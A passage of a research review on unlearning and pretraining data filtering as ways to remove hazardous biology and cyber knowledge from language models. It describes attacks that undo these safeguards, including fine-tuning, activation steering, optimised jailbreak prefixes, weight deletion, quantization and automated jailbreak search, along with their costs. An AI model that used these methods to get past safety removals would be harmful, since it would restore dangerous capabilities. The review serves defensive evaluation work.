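| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The second attack involved no training. Łucki and colleagues ran the original and edited models on the same questions and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer. They then subtracted this average from the edited model's activations as it ran, which restored the whole capability. This requires the original model or a substitute made by fine-tuning the edited one. The last attack recovered the knowledge by deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, which had evidently been blocking it.

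Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to RMU for the prefix attack. Once an RMU model detects a hazardous subject, its activations become noisy, and nothing later in the prompt can remove the noise. The researchers therefore put the adversarial string at the start of the prompt, where it could prevent the model from detecting the subject. They optimised the string on six questions, and it then worked across the benchmark.

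RMU did worse than refusal training against all four attacks. It did better when Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the model's intermediate layers, and it lowered the model's MMLU score by only one point, compared with about eight for their refusal training. But they concluded that existing unlearning methods have the same basic weakness as safety training, since both mostly obscure knowledge.

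### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Training on ten samples is a very small attack. When an attack uses more training text, it is harder to rule out that the text contained some of the answers. Deeb and Roger designed their test, outlined earlier, to allow heavy retraining without this problem.

The facts have to be independent of one another, like the years in which various events of the 20th century took place. After unlearning, the attacker retrains the model on a random part of the collection, T, and tests it on the rest, V. In slightly simplified notation, the developer is looking for the unlearning method U that achieves

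min over U of max over attacks A of Accuracy on V of A_T(U(θ)),

where θ stands for the original weights and the subscript T for the facts available to the attack.

Learning the year of one event doesn't help anyone guess the year of another, so any facts in V that come back must have been in the weights. Retraining on T helps recover them because the developer hid both sets in the same way, and training that undoes the hiding for T tends to undo it for V too.

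A failed attack is weaker evidence, because unlearning that hid each fact by a separate mechanism could pass this test while leaving all the facts in the weights.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, retraining on 628 facts and testing on 157. Besides the historical dates, they used groups of MMLU subjects with little in common and a cleaned version of WMDP. They cleaned WMDP because some of its questions rely on the same information and others test skills. They applied unlearning to ordinary prose and tested with multiple-choice questions, since a model that has really lost a fact should lack it in every format.

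The tests covered three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts while lowering it on other text. For all three, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88%, counting only results in which the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on other material.

Invented facts that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning were harder to recover after unlearning than facts it had learned in pretraining. Developers usually want to remove knowledge from pretraining, but some popular benchmarks teach the model new facts and then measure how well it forgets them. TOFU, for example, uses facts about invented authors. These benchmarks probably make unlearning look more robust than it is.

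### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Other unlearning methods might be harder to undo than RMU. Che and colleagues compared RMU with seven others, all on the same Llama 3 model, and saved eight versions of each during training. A published TAR model, discussed in the section on refusal training, brought the total to 65 models. They attacked each model in 11 ways, five that changed only the input and six that tampered with the activations or weights. For each method, the table shows the best version that remained reasonably fluent.

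| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% |
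| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% |

RMU resisted tampering best in this group, although the model still regained 31 of the 44 points it had lost. Erasure of Language Memory had the lowest score before the attacks, but that score recovered completely. Ranking these methods by their scores right after unlearning would therefore have put the least durable one first.

In some of the fine-tuning attacks, Che and colleagues trained the models on the hazardous papers, so some of the recovered points may reflect new learning. Deeb and Roger's design avoids this ambiguity. But 16 steps of training were enough to undo leading methods, and a model is unlikely to learn much biology in so few steps. Tampering with the weights also gave better results than the input attacks, with less computation.

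### Knowledge that returns when someone rounds the weights

People can also undo unlearning by accident. They often quantize a large model, storing each weight with fewer digits, so that it can run on a cheaper computer. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that this can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains the effect with the formula for rounding. If the weights lie between w_min and w_max and each one gets N bits, the step between neighbouring values is

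Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N.

Quantization rounds every weight to the nearest allowed value. Unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities. If the change is smaller than half the gap between allowed values, the old and new weights will probably round to the same value, which erases the edit.

Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1 and unlearning moves each of them by 0.01. Rounding to 8 bits preserves the edit, because the allowed values are about 0.008 apart and every weight ends up at a different value than it would have without unlearning. Rounding to 4 bits removes most of it, because the allowed values are 0.125 apart and only about 8% of the weights end up at a different value.

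*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, in experiments on a collection of news articles, unlearned models retained on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit quantization. Rounding adds no information about the articles, so the knowledge that returned must have come from the weights. Quantization is an easy test for anyone with a copy of the model because it needs no training data or reference model. But a model that passes may still fail when someone fine-tunes it, and these figures can't be used to predict how well RMU's edit would survive on WMDP.

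### Why the edits come undone

One explanation is that unlearning changes too few directions in the model's activations. Łucki and colleagues reversed RMU by removing one direction per layer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* develops this idea using principal component analysis, which ranks directions, called components, by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and capture what many texts share, such as topic and grammar. The many minor components capture what is particular to each passage.

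Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there. The changes along minor components lasted much better. Under a simplified model of training, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along component k is

1 − exp(−κ · σ_k² · T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, T is the number of retraining steps and κ is a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change along a dominant component, it reverses only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The attacker therefore recovers fastest in exactly the directions that ordinary unlearning changes most.

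Another explanation concerns the loss rather than the activations. Training can end in a sharp minimum, where the loss is low but rises steeply if the weights move even slightly. The 2026 quantization study treats rounding as a small shift ΔW in the weights. At a minimum, the slope is close to zero, so the change in the unlearning loss is roughly

½ · ΔWᵀ H ΔW,

where H measures the curvature. With high curvature, a small shift is enough to undo the unlearning. The same would apply to the small shifts that a few steps of fine-tuning produce.

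The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different repairs. If sharpness is the problem, developers should look for a flatter minimum. Sharpness-aware training does this by minimising the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ).

Sharpness-aware training has helped little against retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports small and inconsistent gains, often with some loss of general ability. In a separate 2026 comparison on WMDP, adding sharpness-aware training to NPO left the model slightly easier to retrain, with a biology score of 38.5% after the attack, compared with 36.4% for NPO alone.

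To make an edit survive rounding, developers can also make larger changes to fewer weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* proposes selecting the most relevant weights and training them at a high learning rate, so that the changes exceed the rounding step.

### Aiming at the minor components

Working on the directions of change has been more successful. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the method introduced in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, removes the dominant part of the activations before calculating the unlearning loss:

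P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k,

where the v_k are the dominant directions and ⟨h, v_k⟩ measures how far h extends along each of them. Training then has to do its work in what remains. An earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), applies a similar filter to the gradients, the signals that determine how each weight should change.

The researchers combined these techniques with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain parts of the network perpendicular to their original outputs. They tested every combination on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure.

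| Method | Biology, before → after retraining | Cyber, before → after retraining | MMLU (biology runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 45.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2% → 39.5% | 31.7% → 43.3% | 63.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 64.5% |

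The last method in the table resisted retraining best. After retraining, the model still scored close to chance (25%) in biology and about seven points above chance in cybersecurity, and it had lost less than a point on MMLU. Learning the retraining facts gives a model almost no information about the test facts, so a model that had never learned the subject should also stay near chance. The biology result therefore comes close to meeting the definition of removal for this one attack.

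Most of the improvement in biology came from CIR, which lowered the score after retraining from 58.8% to 29.7%. MCU lowered it by another three points, but made little difference without CIR. MCU helped more in cybersecurity. When the researchers removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after retraining was 37.6%, no better than without MCU, so the choice of directions mattered. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR also helped on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

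RMU lowered MMLU scores by about 20 points in these experiments, compared with one or two in its developers' tests, so the table may understate its performance. More importantly, the new method has been tested against few kinds of attack, and RMU also looked robust until other people attacked it. The researchers retrained the models and tried one attack on their internal representations, but did not test jailbreaks or quantization.

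### Closing off the gradients

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, meant to make it hard to teach a model forbidden material by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a weight only if a gradient reaches it, and many models contain gates that pass almost no gradient when their input is strongly negative. The method first fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden material to find the gates that this training opens further. It then trains the original model to keep those gates nearly shut whenever it processes such material.

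After a 125-step attack, the sealed Zephyr-7B model scored 34.1% on WMDP biology and 30.2% on cybersecurity, the lowest scores in the comparison. The untreated model scored 65.4% and 43.8%. But plain RMU scored 34.8% in biology after the same attack, and none of the other seven defences ended above 40%. Łucki and colleagues had brought an RMU version of the same model back to 61.6% with 10 samples. The attack on the sealed model used a very low learning rate and was evidently too weak to distinguish good defences from bad ones. Measuring how much gradient sealing adds would require testing it with an attack that breaks RMU.

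### Distilling the unlearned model

Any method that edits the original weights may leave some of the capability behind. Lee and colleagues avoided this in their experiments with Korean and arithmetic by training a model with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned one. Doing this for a large model takes a great deal of compute, so they developed a compromise called UNDO.

In UNDO, the developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then damages all the weights of a copy by adding noise, and finally trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The noise is supposed to destroy the hidden knowledge along with much else, and the imitation restores only what the unlearned model still shows. A setting called α controls how much damage the noise does. A more damaged copy usually needs longer training to recover, so α largely determines how much compute UNDO needs.

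On WMDP, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α at 0.25 after RMU and after another method, MaxEnt, and it made the models more resistant to relearning in every configuration they tried. UNDO takes considerably more computing than unlearning by fine-tuning alone, and they expect it to be worthwhile only where robust removal is critical. But a company that already plans to distil a large model can apply unlearning first and get the extra robustness with very little additional computing.

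This repair has a clearer rationale than the others, because the developer deliberately destroys part of what the weights contain. It also depends on the first step, because the copy can learn any hazardous knowledge that the unlearned model's outputs still reveal.

### When attackers have only prompts

Defenders of unlearning can reply that most of these attacks require access to the model's weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private. Some of those companies let customers fine-tune a model, but Li and colleagues point out that the company can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning, just before deploying the customer's version. RMU needs only a few hundred updates to three layers, so repeating it takes little compute.

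Che and colleagues' results support this defence. For five of their eight methods, the best input attack raised the model's score by no more than two points. With representation rerouting, the score rose from 26% to 28%, and the model kept nearly all of its general ability. A customer who can only type questions would get little hazardous biology out of such a model, even with much effort.

RMU is a less convincing case. Input attacks recovered eight points against it in that study, and Łucki and colleagues' prefix raised the score to 53.9% on a different RMU model. The prefix is only text, but finding it required calculating gradients inside the model, which a customer of a closed service can't do. The attack also recovered less ability than one would expect from the score. Some prefixes got the RMU model to hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Others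 raised the multiple-choice score, but the model still couldn't write usable text.

An attack that needs no access to the weights did better against several other methods. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had a second language model write jailbreaks, keep the most successful ones and improve them over five rounds, with up to 4,220 prompts in total. On 100 biology questions from WMDP, the success rate against six unlearning methods rose from 21–32% to 31–93%.

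These figures overstate the danger, because the attacking model knew the right answer to each question and could try prompts until the target chose it. A real attacker wouldn't know the answer. With four options and thousands of attempts, the search may also get the right letter from a model that knows nothing. Rybak and colleagues didn't run the same search on a model that had never learned the material, which would have shown how often that happens. They tested RMU only on questions about invented authors, where its leakage rose from 0.25% to 16.5%.

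Operators can also defend against prompt attacks with simpler safeguards than unlearning. In Łucki and colleagues' tests, the refusal-trained model resisted the optimised prefix slightly better than the RMU model did. An operator can also lower WMDP scores with prompts and filters, as DRAGON does, and remove these safeguards for a customer with a legitimate need. Unlearning may still be worth adding, since a model that has undergone it is less likely to produce the knowledge if someone gets past a filter. Li and colleagues suggest keeping the original model for approved users such as virologists and giving everyone else the unlearned one. The company then has to check who its users are, and someone could steal the original weights, which still contain the hazardous knowledge, from its servers.

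Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main families of unlearning methods up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found none that produced a model equivalent to one trained without the unwanted data. They consider suppression enough to stop someone from extracting copyrighted text with ordinary questions, but think only true forgetting is a meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, where some attackers will have the model's weights.

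## Keeping knowledge out of pretraining: Deep Ignorance and removable modules

Unlearning is meant to approximate the model a developer would have got by training without the unwanted data. The developer can get closer to that model by filtering out the data before pretraining. The result is very close to the reference model in the definition of removal, so C(S, B) and C(R, B) should nearly match at every attack budget. They don't match exactly, because filters miss some documents and a model can infer part of the missing material from what remains.

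Filtering pretraining data can't remove a capability from a deployed model, because that model has already been trained on the material. The developer has to filter the corpus and pretrain a new model. The capability stays available until the developer retires the old model, which is impossible if its weights are public.

### Two stages of filtering

*Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025 by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the fullest public test of this approach. The researchers pretrained several language models with the same architecture, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only how they filtered the data. The filters were meant to remove the kind of biology that WMDP tests.

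In the first stage, the researchers checked every document against a blocklist of technical terms, which they had used a Llama model to extract from the 24,453 scientific papers behind the WMDP biology questions. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples estimated how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous. Advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens would pass this stage, but steps for creating a pathogen would not. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the language model.

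Deep Ignorance compared two versions of the filter. The strong one removed everything the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This was about 8% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. The weak one was identical in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, which cut the share removed there to about 5%. Both versions removed a lot of harmless text, because the researchers preferred that to missing hazardous documents.

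The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The researchers tested the filtered models on a stricter multiple-choice set and in a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees the list of options and must rate each answer as a continuation of the question, so it can't find the right one by elimination. The filtered models scored no better than chance in the cloze format. On multiple choice they did worse than the unfiltered model but still better than chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such tests. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not fall overall.

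### Retraining a filtered model

Deep Ignorance compares filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on forbidden subjects. (Representation rerouting, which did well in Che and colleagues' tests, is a form of circuit breaking.) Neither approach was clearly better against people who could only type prompts. Circuit breaking produced lower multiple-choice scores and held up better when the prompt included 16 solved examples, but filtering held up better on average against an optimised prefix.

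Filtering worked far better than post-training safeguards when the attacker could change the weights. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' WMDP scores because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

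The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not many. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the computing time reported in *Deep Ignorance* that one full attack costs roughly $50, for about 10 hours on a single high-end chip.

That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text, and in the *Deep Ignorance* tests the attacker started with the WMDP papers. Making the WMDP questions and collecting those papers cost more than $200,000, and *Deep Ignorance* predicts that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. How well the filter protects a real model therefore depends more on how hard the removed material is to find than on computing power.

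Filtering can meet the definition of removal almost by design but give only modest protection against someone who has the weights and the right data, because teaching a capability from scratch may take little training. A model already trained on scientific English and general biology can learn another branch of biology quickly.

### When the prompt contains the answer

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because the model can still use facts it didn't learn in training if the prompt supplies them. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert working from memory and trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so a filtered model with a search tool can use what the tool finds.

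Filtering is less effective for an AI agent that has a browser, or for any model whose user pastes in the missing information. It protects most when that information is hard to find anywhere, and little when a single search would find it.

Models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of a subject as well as the recall of facts about it. The two safeguards together also resisted the other attacks better than either did alone. But every defence failed when the researchers first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts.

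Filtering appears to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Deep Ignorance tested another group's models, trained on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that a model learns precise facts from a few documents but can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text.

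### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents means either discarding useful text along with a hazardous passage or keeping both. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. One version of their method keeps medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them, and the other replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

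The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the words caused a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model would have needed only one seven-thousandth of the compute to match it on medicine. With document filtering, the slowdown was only about 30-fold. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and were not noticeably worse in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

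Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data filtered to remove medical content learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model did. Filtering therefore didn't prevent the models from recognising questions they should refuse, and a developer can combine it with refusal training.

### Two challenges from late 2026

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and some leave viral data out of training as a safeguard. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

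The filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The gap grew with model size, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences closed it. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion in pretraining, and cost between $47 and $79. At the same prices, restoring the 650-million-parameter model cost about $14 and the 150-million-parameter model about $1.

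The rising cost suggests that filtering might hold up better in much larger models, though we can't tell from three sizes how far the trend continues. The experiment also favours the attacker because most viral sequences are public, so the researchers could easily find the data, which *Deep Ignorance* describes as the main obstacle with hazardous text. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

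In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found an even easier way to restore filtered-out knowledge to language models, and a possible remedy. They also targeted medicine, removing the most medical 20% of their training text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters.

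| Treatment | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20× |

The document-filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 300 million. Most of the difference probably comes from the tests used. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers just by adjusting to their vocabulary and style, but it needs a particular fact to answer a WMDP question. The number of tokens a filtered model withstands therefore means little unless we know which test was used.

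In DETER, the developer filters the data and also trains against the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. At the largest size, this raised the number of tokens needed to teach the model the subject to more than 2 million and barely affected its predictions of general text. A DETER model is harder to teach than one that never learned the subject, which goes beyond the definition of removal. The advantage grew with model size, from 3-fold at 113 million parameters to 20-fold at about a billion. But 2 million tokens is about a hundredth of a percent of what the model had trained on.

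### What the large developers have reported

Anthropic has published one filtering experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained medium-sized models from scratch. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general tests. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction in accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. By that measure, the filtered model still had two-thirds of the unfiltered model's knowledge, and the unfiltered model knew little to begin with.

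The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter before training with it. A large model given written instructions was the best classifier on artificial test documents. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their filtered models to see how much hazardous knowledge would return, but recommended that others do so.

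OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss with filters it had built for GPT-4o, according to Fortune (2025). After further training and with a browser, the model still beat human experts on one of OpenAI's biology tests. This fits what *Deep Ignorance* found about retrieval. To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have to compare gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

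Maiwald and colleagues count Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the models whose developers filtered their data. Yet Llama 3 scored 70% on WMDP biology in Che and colleagues' tests, so a developer's statement that it filtered the data does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. Outsiders can rarely check the filtering itself. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the big companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining, for competitive reasons and because of concerns about copyright.

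### Sending knowledge to one part of the network

Filtering the pretraining data produces one model with one set of abilities. A company has to pretrain twice if it wants to give vetted laboratories a model that knows virology and everyone else one that doesn't. It also has to label the data accurately, and hazardous passages are hard to find. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

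Gradient routing, a technique from 2024, addresses both problems. In ordinary training, every piece of text can change every weight. With gradient routing, the developer decides which weights each kind of text may change. The update for weight i becomes

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · mᵢ(x) · gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and the mask mᵢ(x) is 1 if text x may change that weight and 0 if it may not. If hazardous text can change only a small, known set of weights, the developer can delete those weights after training, and the knowledge should go with them.

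Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They reserve a few units in every layer for the unwanted subject and sort the training text into three groups. Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved units. For text labelled as safe, they switch the reserved units off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole network normally. The original method blocked gradients inside the network, which also distorted learning elsewhere. SGTM calculates all the gradients as usual and discards the unwanted ones just before the update.

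The researchers first used SGTM to try to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled, and a filter would have left all of that text in the training data. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model kept only as much Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network.

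Shilov and colleagues attribute this to a self-reinforcing effect. Once the reserved units begin to specialise in Spanish, the model relies mostly on them to predict it, so unlabelled Spanish text mainly changes those units even without a mask. Gradient measurements supported this explanation. Leakage also fell as the models grew, though the largest in this experiment had only 64 million parameters.

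They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles labelled by a real, imperfect classifier. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. To test how lasting the removal was, they fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on all the articles.

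| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary pretraining | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM withstood relearning seven times as long as RMU and as long as the strict filter, while preserving more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. It learned more slowly, needing about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability. Some of SGTM's durability may come from its slightly weaker general performance. When the researchers stopped training a weakly filtered model early so that it matched SGTM on general text, the later stages of relearning looked the same for both models.

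### Four modules, sixteen models

SGTM separates one subject from everything else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. A layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in),

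where E₁ is the large general-purpose part, E₂, E₃ and so on are the added modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The general part is always on.

When the model trains on virology text, it predicts using both its general weights and the virology module, and the module always learns from the result. The developer chooses how often to freeze the general weights on this text. Always freezing them gives the cleanest separation, but makes the model worse at virology even with the module on. In the main experiment, the general weights learned from about half of the sensitive batches. On ordinary text, the researchers occasionally switched on a random module so that the general weights would work equally well with or without it.

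The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion of general text. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 configurations, while filtering would need 16 runs to produce them. The researchers mostly tested configurations with at most one module on. They also tested the model with all four on, and virology performance stayed the same, although the model had never trained with all four on.

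To compare methods, Roland and colleagues calculated a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss ÷ its full training.

A ratio of 1 means a model predicts a subject as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In an earlier experiment with children's stories, one deleted topic had a ratio of 0.61 under GRAM and 0.65 under filtering, while the topics that were kept averaged 0.95 under GRAM and 0.96 under filtering. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, deleting a module again closely matched filtering, and general performance stayed near that of the ordinary model. GRAM needed one training run for this, while filtering needed five.

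When the researchers withheld half the labels, GRAM did much better than filtering. The average ratio for deleted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, because the filter let all the unlabelled hazardous text into the training data. But the researchers withheld the labels at random, and a real classifier is more likely to miss certain kinds of documents, such as those with unusual wording. Roland and colleagues leave that case to future work.

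### How well the deletion holds

To test relearning, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens from each deleted subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method they applied to a finished model, lost most of its effect. However, this attack was about 600 times smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and the researchers expect a larger one to partly restore the missing knowledge even in filtered models.

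The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping only virology. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and the gap between deleted and retained subjects widened as the models grew. Larger models also regained less of the deleted subjects in fine-tuning, but the test favoured them because half a million tokens is a much smaller share of a large model's training data than of a small one's. The gap is also measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones.

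LoRA, an older technique, did nearly as well as GRAM in most of these tests. With LoRA, the developer trains a filtered model and then adds a small set of extra weights for each sensitive subject. LoRA matched GRAM when one set was on, but its performance fell in every subject when the researchers switched on all four. It also had no advantage over filtering when half the labels were missing.

The effect of deleting a module depends on who still has it. If a company deletes the virology module before publishing the weights, people who download the model get something close to a filtered model. If the company instead runs the model on its own servers and switches the module off for most customers, those customers can't reach the knowledge with any prompt. But someone who steals the complete weights can switch the module back on without any training, so access to it needs the same protection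 as access to Mythos 5.

Checking a deletion is also expensive. Roland and colleagues had to train filtered models to show that GRAM matched filtering. A company that adopted GRAM to avoid those extra runs would have no full-size filtered model to compare against. It could compare the two methods in smaller models and assume they also match at full size, or it could fine-tune the large model after deleting a module and look for unusually fast relearning.

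Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* stresses that the work is preliminary. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, which usually correlates with ability on real tasks but isn't the same thing. Nobody yet knows how training the pretrained model to be an assistant would affect the separation between modules. It could spread knowledge between them or strengthen the divisions.

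### Knowledge that will not separate

Anthropic also points out that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering, modules, nor any other method can remove one and leave the other. The experiments on harmless substitutes already show this to some degree. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter model, filtering out medical documents raised the loss on medical exam questions by 1.27. It also raised the loss by 0.44 on questions about biology, a subject they wanted to keep, but by only 0.03 on general questions.

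Because of entanglement, a model can also regain filtered knowledge by training on permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, all of which the filter would have allowed. Its predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63% of the gap that filtering had opened between it and the original unfiltered model. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so a gap remained.

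A developer can respond by filtering more widely, but the model then loses more of its useful knowledge. For virology, the developer may be able to choose a filter that most users never notice. Cybersecurity is harder, because a programmer who repairs a vulnerability has to understand how an attacker would use it.

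## Leaving cyber training out of Claude Opus

Anthropic kept programming in the training of its publicly available Opus models but left out hacking exercises, a narrower approach than filtering the pretraining data. This is the main public case of a developer trying to limit one ability in a production model by choosing what to train it on.

### What Anthropic said it left out

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing and said it would test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first. Opus 4.7 was the first of these. Anthropic said that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it tried to lower them more than the model's other abilities. The statement doesn't specify what the efforts were, whether they worked, or whether they affected the released model.

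Anthropic made a different claim about the next two models. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published on 24 July, says the company "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 system card makes a slightly weaker claim, that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on such tasks. Anthropic says the same about Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model.

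Reducing an ability and not teaching it can fail in different ways. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 to be worse at hacking, someone might undo that with a little retraining, as with RMU. If Anthropic left hacking exercises out of Opus 5's training, there is nothing to undo, but the model may still learn to hack from the rest of its training.

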